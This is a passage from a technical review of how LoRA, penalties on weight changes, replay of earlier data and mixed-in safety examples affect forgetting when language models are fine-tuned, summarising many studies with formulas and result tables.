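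The low rank also limits which inputs the correction affects. The correction adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}A(Bx)$ to the output, where $Bx$ is a list of only $r$ numbers. If they are all zero, the output stays the same. At rank 16, this is true of every input in a subspace with at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. But inputs from older tasks will rarely lie exactly in that subspace, so their outputs can still change, and even a rank-1 correction can do serious damage if it is large enough.

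Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is initially zero and the model is identical to the original. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because both of their gradients would be zero. The gradient for $A$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}GB^\top$ and the gradient for $B$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}A^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient for the whole matrix (how the loss changes with each entry).

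The factor $\alpha/r$ keeps the correction from growing with the rank. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, this makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank. But raising the rank without changing $\alpha$ weakens the correction. With $\alpha$ at 32, the factor falls from 2 at rank 16 to 0.125 at rank 256. Many researchers therefore set $\alpha$ to $2r$, which fixes the factor at 2. LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*. A study that uses the same rate for both methods may therefore undertrain LoRA, which makes it appear to forget less.

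The trainer must also choose which matrices to adapt. Early users adapted only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. Most now include the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Thinking Machines found that adapters in the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trained values. It also found that small ranks are enough for RL.

### Learning less and forgetting less

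The main early evidence on forgetting comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For each subject, they tried instruction tuning on 73 to 103 million tokens of questions and answers, and continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or web text. They measured learning with HumanEval and GSM8K, and retention by average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

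| Training | New task: LoRA / full | Older tasks: LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.498 / 0.497 | 0.509 (rank 64) / 0.414 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.224 / 0.263 | 0.617 / 0.545 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.634 / 0.642 | 0.567 / 0.559 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.203 / 0.293 | 0.616 / 0.613 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256 except where marked, and a method's two scores don't always come from the same length of training. The largest difference in retention, 0.509 for LoRA against 0.414 for full fine-tuning after instruction tuning on code, comes from a comparison in which LoRA had learned less. At rank 64, it had reached only 0.417 on HumanEval after four epochs. The rank 256 result is better evidence for LoRA, because at that rank it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less.

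In mathematics LoRA had no such advantage. After instruction tuning, it retained almost the same amount as full fine-tuning, but it took eight epochs to reach its best score, while full fine-tuning took four. In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning learned far more with almost no extra forgetting. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between learning and forgetting seems to favour LoRA for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, but caution that results vary so much between datasets that it is hard to say whether the two methods' trade-offs differ fundamentally. Within LoRA, a higher rank generally meant more learning and more forgetting.

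Two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, weight decay (which continually shrinks the weights) and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the model during training), left forgetting on the code data about as high as it was without them. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning with either method and forgot much less. It also kept the model's answers more varied. In 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, LoRA models produced more distinct programs than fully fine-tuned ones, though fewer than the starting model. This suggests that LoRA keeps the model's output probabilities closer to their starting point, much as RL does. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports evidence that LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning.

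Biderman and colleagues searched widely over learning rates but compared the methods at the rates that gave the most learning. Later studies have challenged the general claim that LoRA forgets less. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning with a well-chosen rate could beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found similar forgetting at equal learning, and *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found more forgetting with LoRA. Biderman and colleagues' three retention benchmarks also don't cover safety. LoRA alone is unlikely to protect refusals, which Cao and colleagues saw weaken whenever they trained a small add-on on Alpaca. Variants such as Safe LoRA add a separate step to protect them.

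### Why a low-rank update might behave differently

One possible explanation is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions than LoRA can. Researchers count these directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each piece takes the part of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ are called singular vectors, and the numbers $\sigma_i$ are called singular values.

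Biderman and colleagues found that capturing 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning updates required a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, even at the first checkpoint, and that the required rank grew with further training. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found something similar in a model with 3 billion weights, trained to follow multi-step procedures in conversations about travel. The full updates had an average effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) of 888. Even the best possible correction of rank 128 would have captured only 42.5% of their energy (the sum of the squared changes).

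This could explain why LoRA sometimes learns less, but the evidence doesn't show that the extra directions are necessary. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values. They also measured the rank only in continued pretraining on code. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, so the task can't have required a higher-rank update. A high rank also doesn't always mean more forgetting, since full fine-tuning caused hardly more forgetting than LoRA in mathematics.

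A second explanation is that the two methods lead a model to rely on different features, meaning patterns that help it predict the answer. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, presented in 2026, reports that full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task, while LoRA favours features already common in the pretraining data. If every spam message in a training set ended with the same unusual symbol, full fine-tuning would tend to pick up the symbol because it is the simpler clue. LoRA would tend to pick up the tone of the messages, which is closer to what the model learned in pretraining.

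This "similarity bias" would plausibly reduce forgetting, because a model that reuses existing features is less likely to overwrite them. It could also slow learning when a task needs features that were rare in pretraining. Biderman and colleagues found that rank 64 was nearly enough for mathematics problems in English, and they similarly suggest this may be because such problems resemble the pretraining data more than code does.

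### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also cause a kind of damage that full fine-tuning mostly avoids. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. A singular vector $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

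$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix, the cosine measures how closely two directions agree, and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. It may seem odd that a vector can differ from all the old directions when together they span the whole space. But a vector that combines 4,096 perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with each of them.

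Intruders appeared in LoRA versions of RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, and in the Llama-2-7B models from Biderman and colleagues. They were almost absent from the ten strongest directions after full fine-tuning, and they disappeared when LoRA's rank was very high, as in a mathematics model at rank 2,048. The number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates (rank correlation 0.971) and less strongly in Llama-2-7B (0.59). It did not correlate to a statistically significant degree with accuracy on the new task in either model.

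To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and multiplied its strength by a number $\lambda$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and a $\lambda$ of 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting, measured by how well the model predicted pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. A RoBERTa model lost a similar share of its forgetting without lowering accuracy. Strengthening the intruders made forgetting worse, and so did weakening original directions of similar strength. These tests are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting under LoRA, though two thirds of the forgetting remained in the Llama example.

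Intruders help explain why results for LoRA vary so much, but not why LoRA would forget less than full fine-tuning, which produces almost no intruders. In RoBERTa models that had learned the new task equally well, LoRA usually forgot less, so its advantage there was not just a result of weak learning. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Keeping $\alpha$ at 8 instead of setting it to $2r$ also led to more intruders and more forgetting, although accuracy on the new task was the same.

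LoRA's advantage also reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the model after each one. LoRA and full fine-tuning started with equal accuracy on the first task, but LoRA lost older abilities faster, especially at low ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions to the model, and the researchers suggest keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them.

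Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute intruders to how concentrated LoRA's changes are. In the two models they examined, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 345 to 385 directions, while LoRA made a comparable amount of change in at most $r$ directions. According to their theory, an intruder appears once the strongest direction of the update passes a threshold that depends on the original matrix's singular values. The strongest directions in the full updates were 100 to 200 times too weak to pass it. The theory predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of cases, though intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted.

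Raising the rank doesn't necessarily spread the update across more directions. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) found that LoRA often uses far fewer directions than its rank allows. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) adds a penalty meant to make the update use more of them.

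### A striking result from BERT

The strongest recent figures in LoRA's favour come from a much smaller model. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, an early language model used for classification, on four tasks in a row and measured how much accuracy on each earlier task fell between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. Over five runs, the average drop was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA at rank 8. For RoBERTa, the drops were 24.2 and 1.7 points.

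Yet full fine-tuning had the higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. No training followed the last of the four tasks, so adding three quarters of the average drop to the final figure gives the average accuracy just after each task was trained. This was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA, so most of the difference in forgetting may reflect how little LoRA had learned. Pandey reports a single learning rate of 0.00002, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Weak learning may also explain the conflict with Shuttleworth and colleagues, whose LoRA models matched full fine-tuning on the first task and then forgot more.

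Pandey's other experiments suggest that freezing most of the model matters more than the low rank of the update. In exploratory runs, forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. Training only the final classifier, with no low-rank matrices, gave results close to LoRA's. Pandey also tried elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It led to 15.5 points of forgetting, far more than LoRA, but had the best final accuracy, at 67.0%. A developer who wants the best overall performance on the four tasks would therefore choose it over LoRA.

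### Penalising changes that matter for older tasks

LaLoRA applies the idea behind elastic weight consolidation to LoRA itself. Before fine-tuning, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, run a small sample of older data through the model and estimate how sensitive its answers are to each number in the adapter. Training then lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2,$$

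where $\theta_i$ is a number in $A$ or $B$, $\mu_i$ its starting value and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers, added up over the sample. It serves as an estimate of curvature, or how steeply the loss on older data rises as $\theta_i$ moves away from its start. The adapter can thus change freely where older abilities are insensitive to it.

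Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured older abilities with the three benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues used. They compared LaLoRA with a penalty that applies equally to every number in the adapter. They also tested MIGU, which updates only the weights tied to large outputs, and MiLoRA, which starts the adapter in the original matrix's weakest directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

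| Method | Older tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, strong penalty | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, weaker penalty | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Uniform penalty, strong | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Uniform penalty, weaker | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| MIGU, best GSM8K result | 63.8 | 25.3 |
| MiLoRA | 62.3 | 24.2 |

With the strong penalty, LaLoRA recovered 4 points on older tasks and lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, a loss within the variation between runs. A strong uniform penalty lowered the GSM8K score by 6.4 points, so the curvature estimate made a clear difference here. With weaker penalties the two methods were practically tied, and MIGU did equally well. LaLoRA's results may also be somewhat inflated, because the data for estimating curvature came from the same three benchmarks that were used to measure forgetting. But a sample from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone helped on all three, so the protection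 does extend beyond the benchmark that supplies the data.

### Limiting the strength of the update

Spectral clipping sets a direct limit on how strong the adapter can become, without needing any older data. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, write the correction as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths $s_n$ of its directions. During training they apply the rule

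$$s_n \leftarrow \min(\max(s_n, 0), \bar{\sigma}),$$

which resets negative strengths to zero and cuts any above $\bar{\sigma}$ down to that value. They take $\bar{\sigma}$ from the singular values of the original matrix, so that each layer has a limit suited to its own scale.

They trained Llama-2-7B on eight commonsense reasoning tasks and measured its perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It was 6.61 before training, 11.36 after plain LoRA and 8.29 with clipping. Clipping raised average accuracy on the new tasks from 77.6% to 81.0%, so the model did not forget less because it learned less. They also trained RoBERTa on a paraphrase task. With plain LoRA, its accuracy on a test based on its pretraining data fell from 61.6% to 3.8%. With clipping, it still fell to 32.0%.

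Wi and Park also offer a proof that stronger updates erode pretrained knowledge, but it is less persuasive than the experiments. The loss it guarantees is proportional to the model's sensitivity in its least sensitive direction, and that sensitivity could be close to zero in a large model.

Xie and Alanwar's experiments suggest that a developer may get much of this benefit without a new method. In Mistral-7B, LoRA at rank 256 created intruders in 91% of the adapted matrices, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.71 and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 9.2 points. Limiting the adapter's strength in each layer according to their theory cut the rise in perplexity to 1.77, and halving the learning rate cut it to 1.12, both with no loss on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B, whose updates were mostly well below the threshold, had forgotten little and gained almost nothing from either change.

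## The case for replaying earlier data

Replay trains the model on the new task together with material it already handled well, so losing an old ability raises the training loss. The material can come from the model's original training data or from a substitute. Unlike LoRA, replay leaves all the weights free to change. Like LoRA, it needs no grader. In several recent experiments, replay removed most of the forgetting with little or no loss of performance on the new task, but the results depend heavily on what the trainer replays.

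### A second loss, or a share of the data

The trainer can add replay to the loss as a second term:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the new examples, $L_{\text{replay}}$ the loss on older material, and $\lambda$ the weight given to the older material. A simpler method is to mix older examples into the training data until they make up a share $p$ of it. The average loss is then $(1-p)L_{\text{task}} + pL_{\text{replay}}$, and dividing by $1-p$ turns this into the first formula with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A replay share of 1% therefore corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, and a share of 50% to a $\lambda$ of 1. Published experiments run from shares of 0.1% to a $\lambda$ of 10, which corresponds to a share of 91%, so "fine-tuning with replay" can mean very different things.

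The older material can come from four places:

| Replayed material | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The original corpus, which is unpublished for most open models |
| Instruction data | Prompts and answers from the model's later training, or similar ones |
| An open substitute corpus | A public collection that resembles the original |
| The model's own text | A copy of the model from before fine-tuning |

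Developers who don't know what a model was pretrained on usually take code and English text for replay from open collections, according to *Reading the News* (2026), which adapted language models to Swedish journalism. Self-generated replay avoids the need to find text that closely matches the pretraining data.

### Replaying text the model wrote itself

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first tried self-generated replay on a toy model with 2 million weights. The model learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it forgot the earlier tasks whenever it learned a new one. The researchers then froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the old tasks from the copy and added them to the training data, which stopped the forgetting entirely.

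They next pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, with $\lambda$ set to 10. They compared two replay losses. The next-token loss is the ordinary SFT loss, applied to the replayed text. The KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the frozen starting model. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but became worse at predicting its pretraining text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, with both real pretraining text and self-generated text, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning. However, every method used the same learning rate of 0.00001, so this was not a fair test of LoRA.

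An instruction-tuned model is harder to sample from. Its developers usually train it only on the assistant's side of conversations, so it may be poor at inventing users' prompts. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text in pretraining, and it still produced text much like a pretraining corpus, including the opening of a clinical trial report, a history of the Cinderella story and a Python script.

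They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to the model's own text or to a substitute, the pretraining data of OLMo 3. Training on the substitute text with the next-token loss made the model forget more than it did with no replay.

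### Why the two losses agree on the model's own text

For pieces of text $x$, the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the model in training $\pi$ splits into two sums:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\log \pi_0(x) \;-\; \sum_x \pi_0(x)\log \pi(x).$$

The first sum doesn't depend on $\pi$, so training can't change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average next-token loss of $\pi$ on text sampled from $\pi_0$. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant on self-generated text, so on average they move the weights in the same direction.

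Individual training steps can still differ a great deal. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in a text, and that the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model computes such probabilities from a score for each token, and the gradient of either loss with respect to the scores is the current probabilities minus the target. With the KL penalty, the target is (0.9, 0.1), so a model that hasn't changed gets a gradient of exactly zero. With the next-token loss, the target is whichever token was sampled:

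- If it was the first token, the gradient is (0.9, 0.1) − (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.1).
- If it was the second, the gradient is (0.9, 0.1) − (0, 1) = (0.9, −0.9).

The first case happens nine times as often, so the two cancel out on average, but each sample still changes the model even when it has forgotten nothing. Marek and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results of the next-token loss to this noise and to their small replay batches.

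On substitute text, the losses no longer agree even on average. If the two tokens are equally common at this point in the OLMo data, the next-token loss pulls the model towards (0.5, 0.5), so the model has to learn a second new distribution in addition to Verilog. The target of the KL penalty is still (0.9, 0.1), because the substitute text only provides the contexts for comparing the two models. The KL penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer without the original data, although it also requires running the starting model on the replayed text.

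Unlike the usual KL penalty in RL, this one measures change on older material, which is roughly what Luo and colleagues called for.

### The model's own answers to general instructions

Multiple-choice tests like those in the Verilog experiment can miss damage to a model's writing. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 questions and short answers about new facts, taken either from biomedical articles or from documents on energy and engineering. One of the models, SmolLM3-3B, gained 21 points of accuracy on the new biomedical questions, but its instruction-following score (IFEval) fell from 71% to 9%. Across all the runs, the median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which they scored by the probabilities of the four options, fell by only 0.4 points.

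Their remedy was to have each starting model answer 9,600 general instructions once and to replay those answers during fine-tuning. They compared this with other kinds of replay. In the table, forgetting is the average decline on five benchmarks, and all figures are percentage points averaged over the three models and two subjects.

| Replayed material | Replay loss | New facts learned | Change in IFEval | Forgetting |
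|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new task's own answers | KL | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text sampled from a start token | KL | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| General instructions with a dataset's answers | Next-token | 15.7 | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| General instructions with the model's answers | Next-token | 15.0 | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| General instructions with the model's answers | KL | 15.5 | −2.6 | 2.4 |

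The models learned about equally well in every row, so weak learning does not explain the differences in forgetting. The choice of loss made little difference once the model was replaying its own answers, and the choice of replay material mattered far more. Replaying text sampled from a start token still left a 14-point drop in instruction following, probably because that text contains no conversations. Shi and colleagues used Marek and colleagues' sampling method but not their other settings, so start-token replay may be able to reduce forgetting below the 9.2 points reported.

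Self-SFT also used answers the model had written in advance, yet it led to heavy forgetting. Its answers were to the new task's prompts, whereas the replayed answers covered the abilities the developer wanted to keep.

Shi and colleagues chose replay prompts that resemble their tests, with instructions, mathematics and code in both. They didn't test whether replay also protects abilities missing from the replay data, and they name safety behaviour as one such ability. Replay data can also include refusals.

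### How much replay is enough

The most quoted figure is 1%. It comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, who fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of replayed pretraining text from zero to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and found that one formula predicts the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

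$$L_{\text{pt}} = L^0_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $L^0_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model, and replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$.

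For mathematics problems, $B$ is 9,135 and $\alpha$ is 0.74. A replay share of 1% then has the same effect as making the model 92 times as large, and divides the middle term by about 28. For Wikipedia, $B$ is 287 and $\alpha$ is 0.53, so the same 1% halves the term. Wikipedia also resembles the pretraining text more closely and causes less forgetting, so replay helps most where forgetting is worst. Replay does not reduce the constant $E$, which is about 0.05 for most kinds of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining.

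One percent replay can be very little text. In one run, the model reached its best score on the new domain after seeing only about 600,000 replayed tokens. But a small replay set can become less effective over a long run. When the model saw the same few tokens many times, it began to memorise them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

The 1% rule doesn't hold for heavier training. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, studied continued pretraining, in which a model trains on a large body of raw text from a new domain. When they trained a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights on legal text, its loss on general text rose by 0.125 and its benchmark scores fell by 6.7 points, even with 10% replay. A likely reason is the amount of new text, since the formula above predicts more forgetting as $D$ grows.

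The paper's method sets the replay share automatically. At each step, it scores twice as many candidate examples as it needs and puts the highest-scoring half into the batch. A new example scores highly if the model predicts it much worse than a specialist model already trained on the new domain. An old example scores highly if the model predicts it worse than the starting model did. The model has forgotten nothing at the start of training, so the replay share begins near zero, then later climbs to between 19% and 32%. On legal text, general loss rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with a fixed 10% replay share, while the model learned the new domain equally well.

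The advantage is less clear on benchmark scores. When Thede and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on German with substitute replay data, their method lost 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 for plain 32% replay, though the model trained with plain replay learned German slightly less well. Their method also requires training the specialist model first, although a smaller model can do much of this work. Batches chosen by a 4-billion-weight model protected a 35-billion-weight model about as well as 32% fixed replay did.

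Other researchers borrow from the way people review flashcards. *When to Review* (2026) chooses which old examples to repeat at each step, because sampling them evenly can waste training on material the model still knows. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, replay old examples at widening intervals and favour those the model seems to be forgetting. In tests with three models and three tasks in a row, average scores were 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with a fixed replay schedule, and training took about 5% longer. Fixed replay had gained only 0.5 to 0.7 points over no replay. The gains are modest, and a developer fine-tuning once on a single task can probably ignore scheduling.

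### Learning rates and the limits of capacity

A low learning rate is the easiest protection against forgetting, but it makes training slow. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. When the learning rate was already low, halving it doubled the number of steps but barely reduced forgetting. Replaying English in each batch let them use a high learning rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, without the heavy forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. Replay can therefore offset some of the extra computation it requires. Even with replay, lower learning rates still reduced forgetting further.

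Another optimiser setting may help. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output weights of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by a measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant, so weights with tiny gradients can still move a long way. Raising that constant for the output layer alone, without using any old data, removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven settings. Combining this change with replay removed about 80% in a test with a Qwen model and Korean text.

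Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so one with 6 million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained one such model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. With a KL penalty on self-generated text, the lightly trained model improved in Spanish and kept its English, while the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. In related runs, a strong penalty kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target Spanish loss even after 100 epochs, while a weak penalty let them reach it but caused severe forgetting.

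This could matter because developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. But most of these experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring it. Nobody has shown where the limit is for the models that companies fine-tune.

### Replay can also improve the new task

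Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that training on old data can help a model learn the new task, although one would expect it to come at that task's expense. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target domain. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, where a figure of 2 means that training without replay would need twice as much target data to do as well.

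| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay plus some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (Flan) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code (StarCoder) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Mid-training places the target data at the end of pretraining, under the same learning-rate schedule, instead of in a separate stage. The last two columns use mid-training without replay as their baseline.

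The effect also appeared in larger models. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%. The general data helped more than adding demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. For a Llama model learning Basque, replaying general web text improved accuracy on a reasoning test by up to 2%.

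Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may help by making the change of data less abrupt and giving the model more steps to recover. Replay may also keep the model from memorising the quirks of a small dataset. They reproduced this second effect in a simple linear regression but haven't established which of the two matters in language models.

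Replay lengthens training. If it makes up a share $\rho$ of the steps, fine-tuning takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps to cover the same new data, so a share of 75% quadruples the number of steps. The benefit also disappears when pretraining already covered the domain. When three quarters of the target data was moved into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

The last column of the table shows that replay does not fully substitute for seeing the domain early. For instructions and mathematics, moving some of the target data to the first stage of training gave much better results than replay alone. The same was true of symbolic music in larger models, with a billion weights. Replaying general text at 10% or 20% during fine-tuning slowed overfitting, but models that had already seen the music in pretraining predicted it better, even when fine-tuned without replay.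 Models with early exposure to a domain also forget less general knowledge in fine-tuning, because they have less left to learn. But most developers start from someone else's finished model and can't choose its pretraining data.

### Replay in a 120-billion-weight model

Locai Labs, a small company, used replay at a much larger scale to build Jupiter-N (Drayson, 2026, *Jupiter-N Technical Report*). It adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, to speak Welsh, follow British customs and operate a computer terminal. Nvidia, which developed Nemotron, has published the model's training data, so Locai could combine several kinds of replay: 15,000 conversations from the original instruction data, 8,200 fresh answers by Nemotron to general prompts, and about 2,000 of Nemotron's reasoning traces. These made up about 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because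 the terminal sessions were long. Locai trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for one epoch, which took a little over nine hours on eight GPUs.

The model improved on its new tasks and lost nothing measurable on the old ones:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2 (terminal use) | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Welsh version of MMLU | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| IFEval, without reasoning | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.0 |
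| AgentHarm, without reasoning (lower is safer) | 78.6 | 73.4 |

Replay may not be what limited the damage to the large model. Locai didn't train a version without it, and the LoRA adapter and low learning rate could have been enough on their own. The closest comparison is a series of trial runs on a Nemotron model with 4 billion weights. Its IFEval score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without synthetic replay, but only to 88.2% with it. Its GSM8K score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without synthetic replay and to 81.1% with it. Drayson cautions that other settings also changed between these runs. The replayed answers came from chat and instruction-following prompts, which may be why they didn't help with mathematics.

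## The case for mixing in safety examples

Replay protects the abilities that the replayed data exercise, but most general instruction datasets contain few refusals. Safety-data mixing addresses this by adding harmful requests with safe answers to the fine-tuning data. A few hundred examples can sharply reduce compliance with harmful requests. But some widely used safety datasets make models less safe, and too many refusals in the data lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Refusal examples also do little to prevent bad advice in reply to innocent questions.

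### What a safety example contains

A safety example, like any other SFT example, is a prompt and an answer to reproduce. For instance, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) pairs a request for a guide to breaking into a house with an answer that declines, mentions the law and offers help with something legal. The trainer shuffles such pairs into the task data and applies the same loss to every example.

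Developers can't rely on general instruction data to include safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues read 50 answers that a model trained only on Alpaca gave to malicious instructions, and judged 44 unsafe. For Guanaco, a model trained on conversations from the Open Assistant project, the figure was 24, probably because those conversations include some refusals. Replaying a model's own answers to general instructions has the same weakness, since a harmless prompt gives the model nothing to refuse.

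### How many examples it takes

Bianchi and colleagues built their safety data from 2,000 questions in a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrased the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers, which the researchers reviewed. They added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and used the mix to train LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights and a Falcon model with 7 billion. These models had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows how well a small safety set can instil refusals but not how well it can preserve them.

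Harmfulness, which a classifier scored from 0 to 4, began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Ordinary abilities hardly changed. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the smaller LLaMA model scored 79.7% without safety data and 79.3% with 2,000 safety examples.

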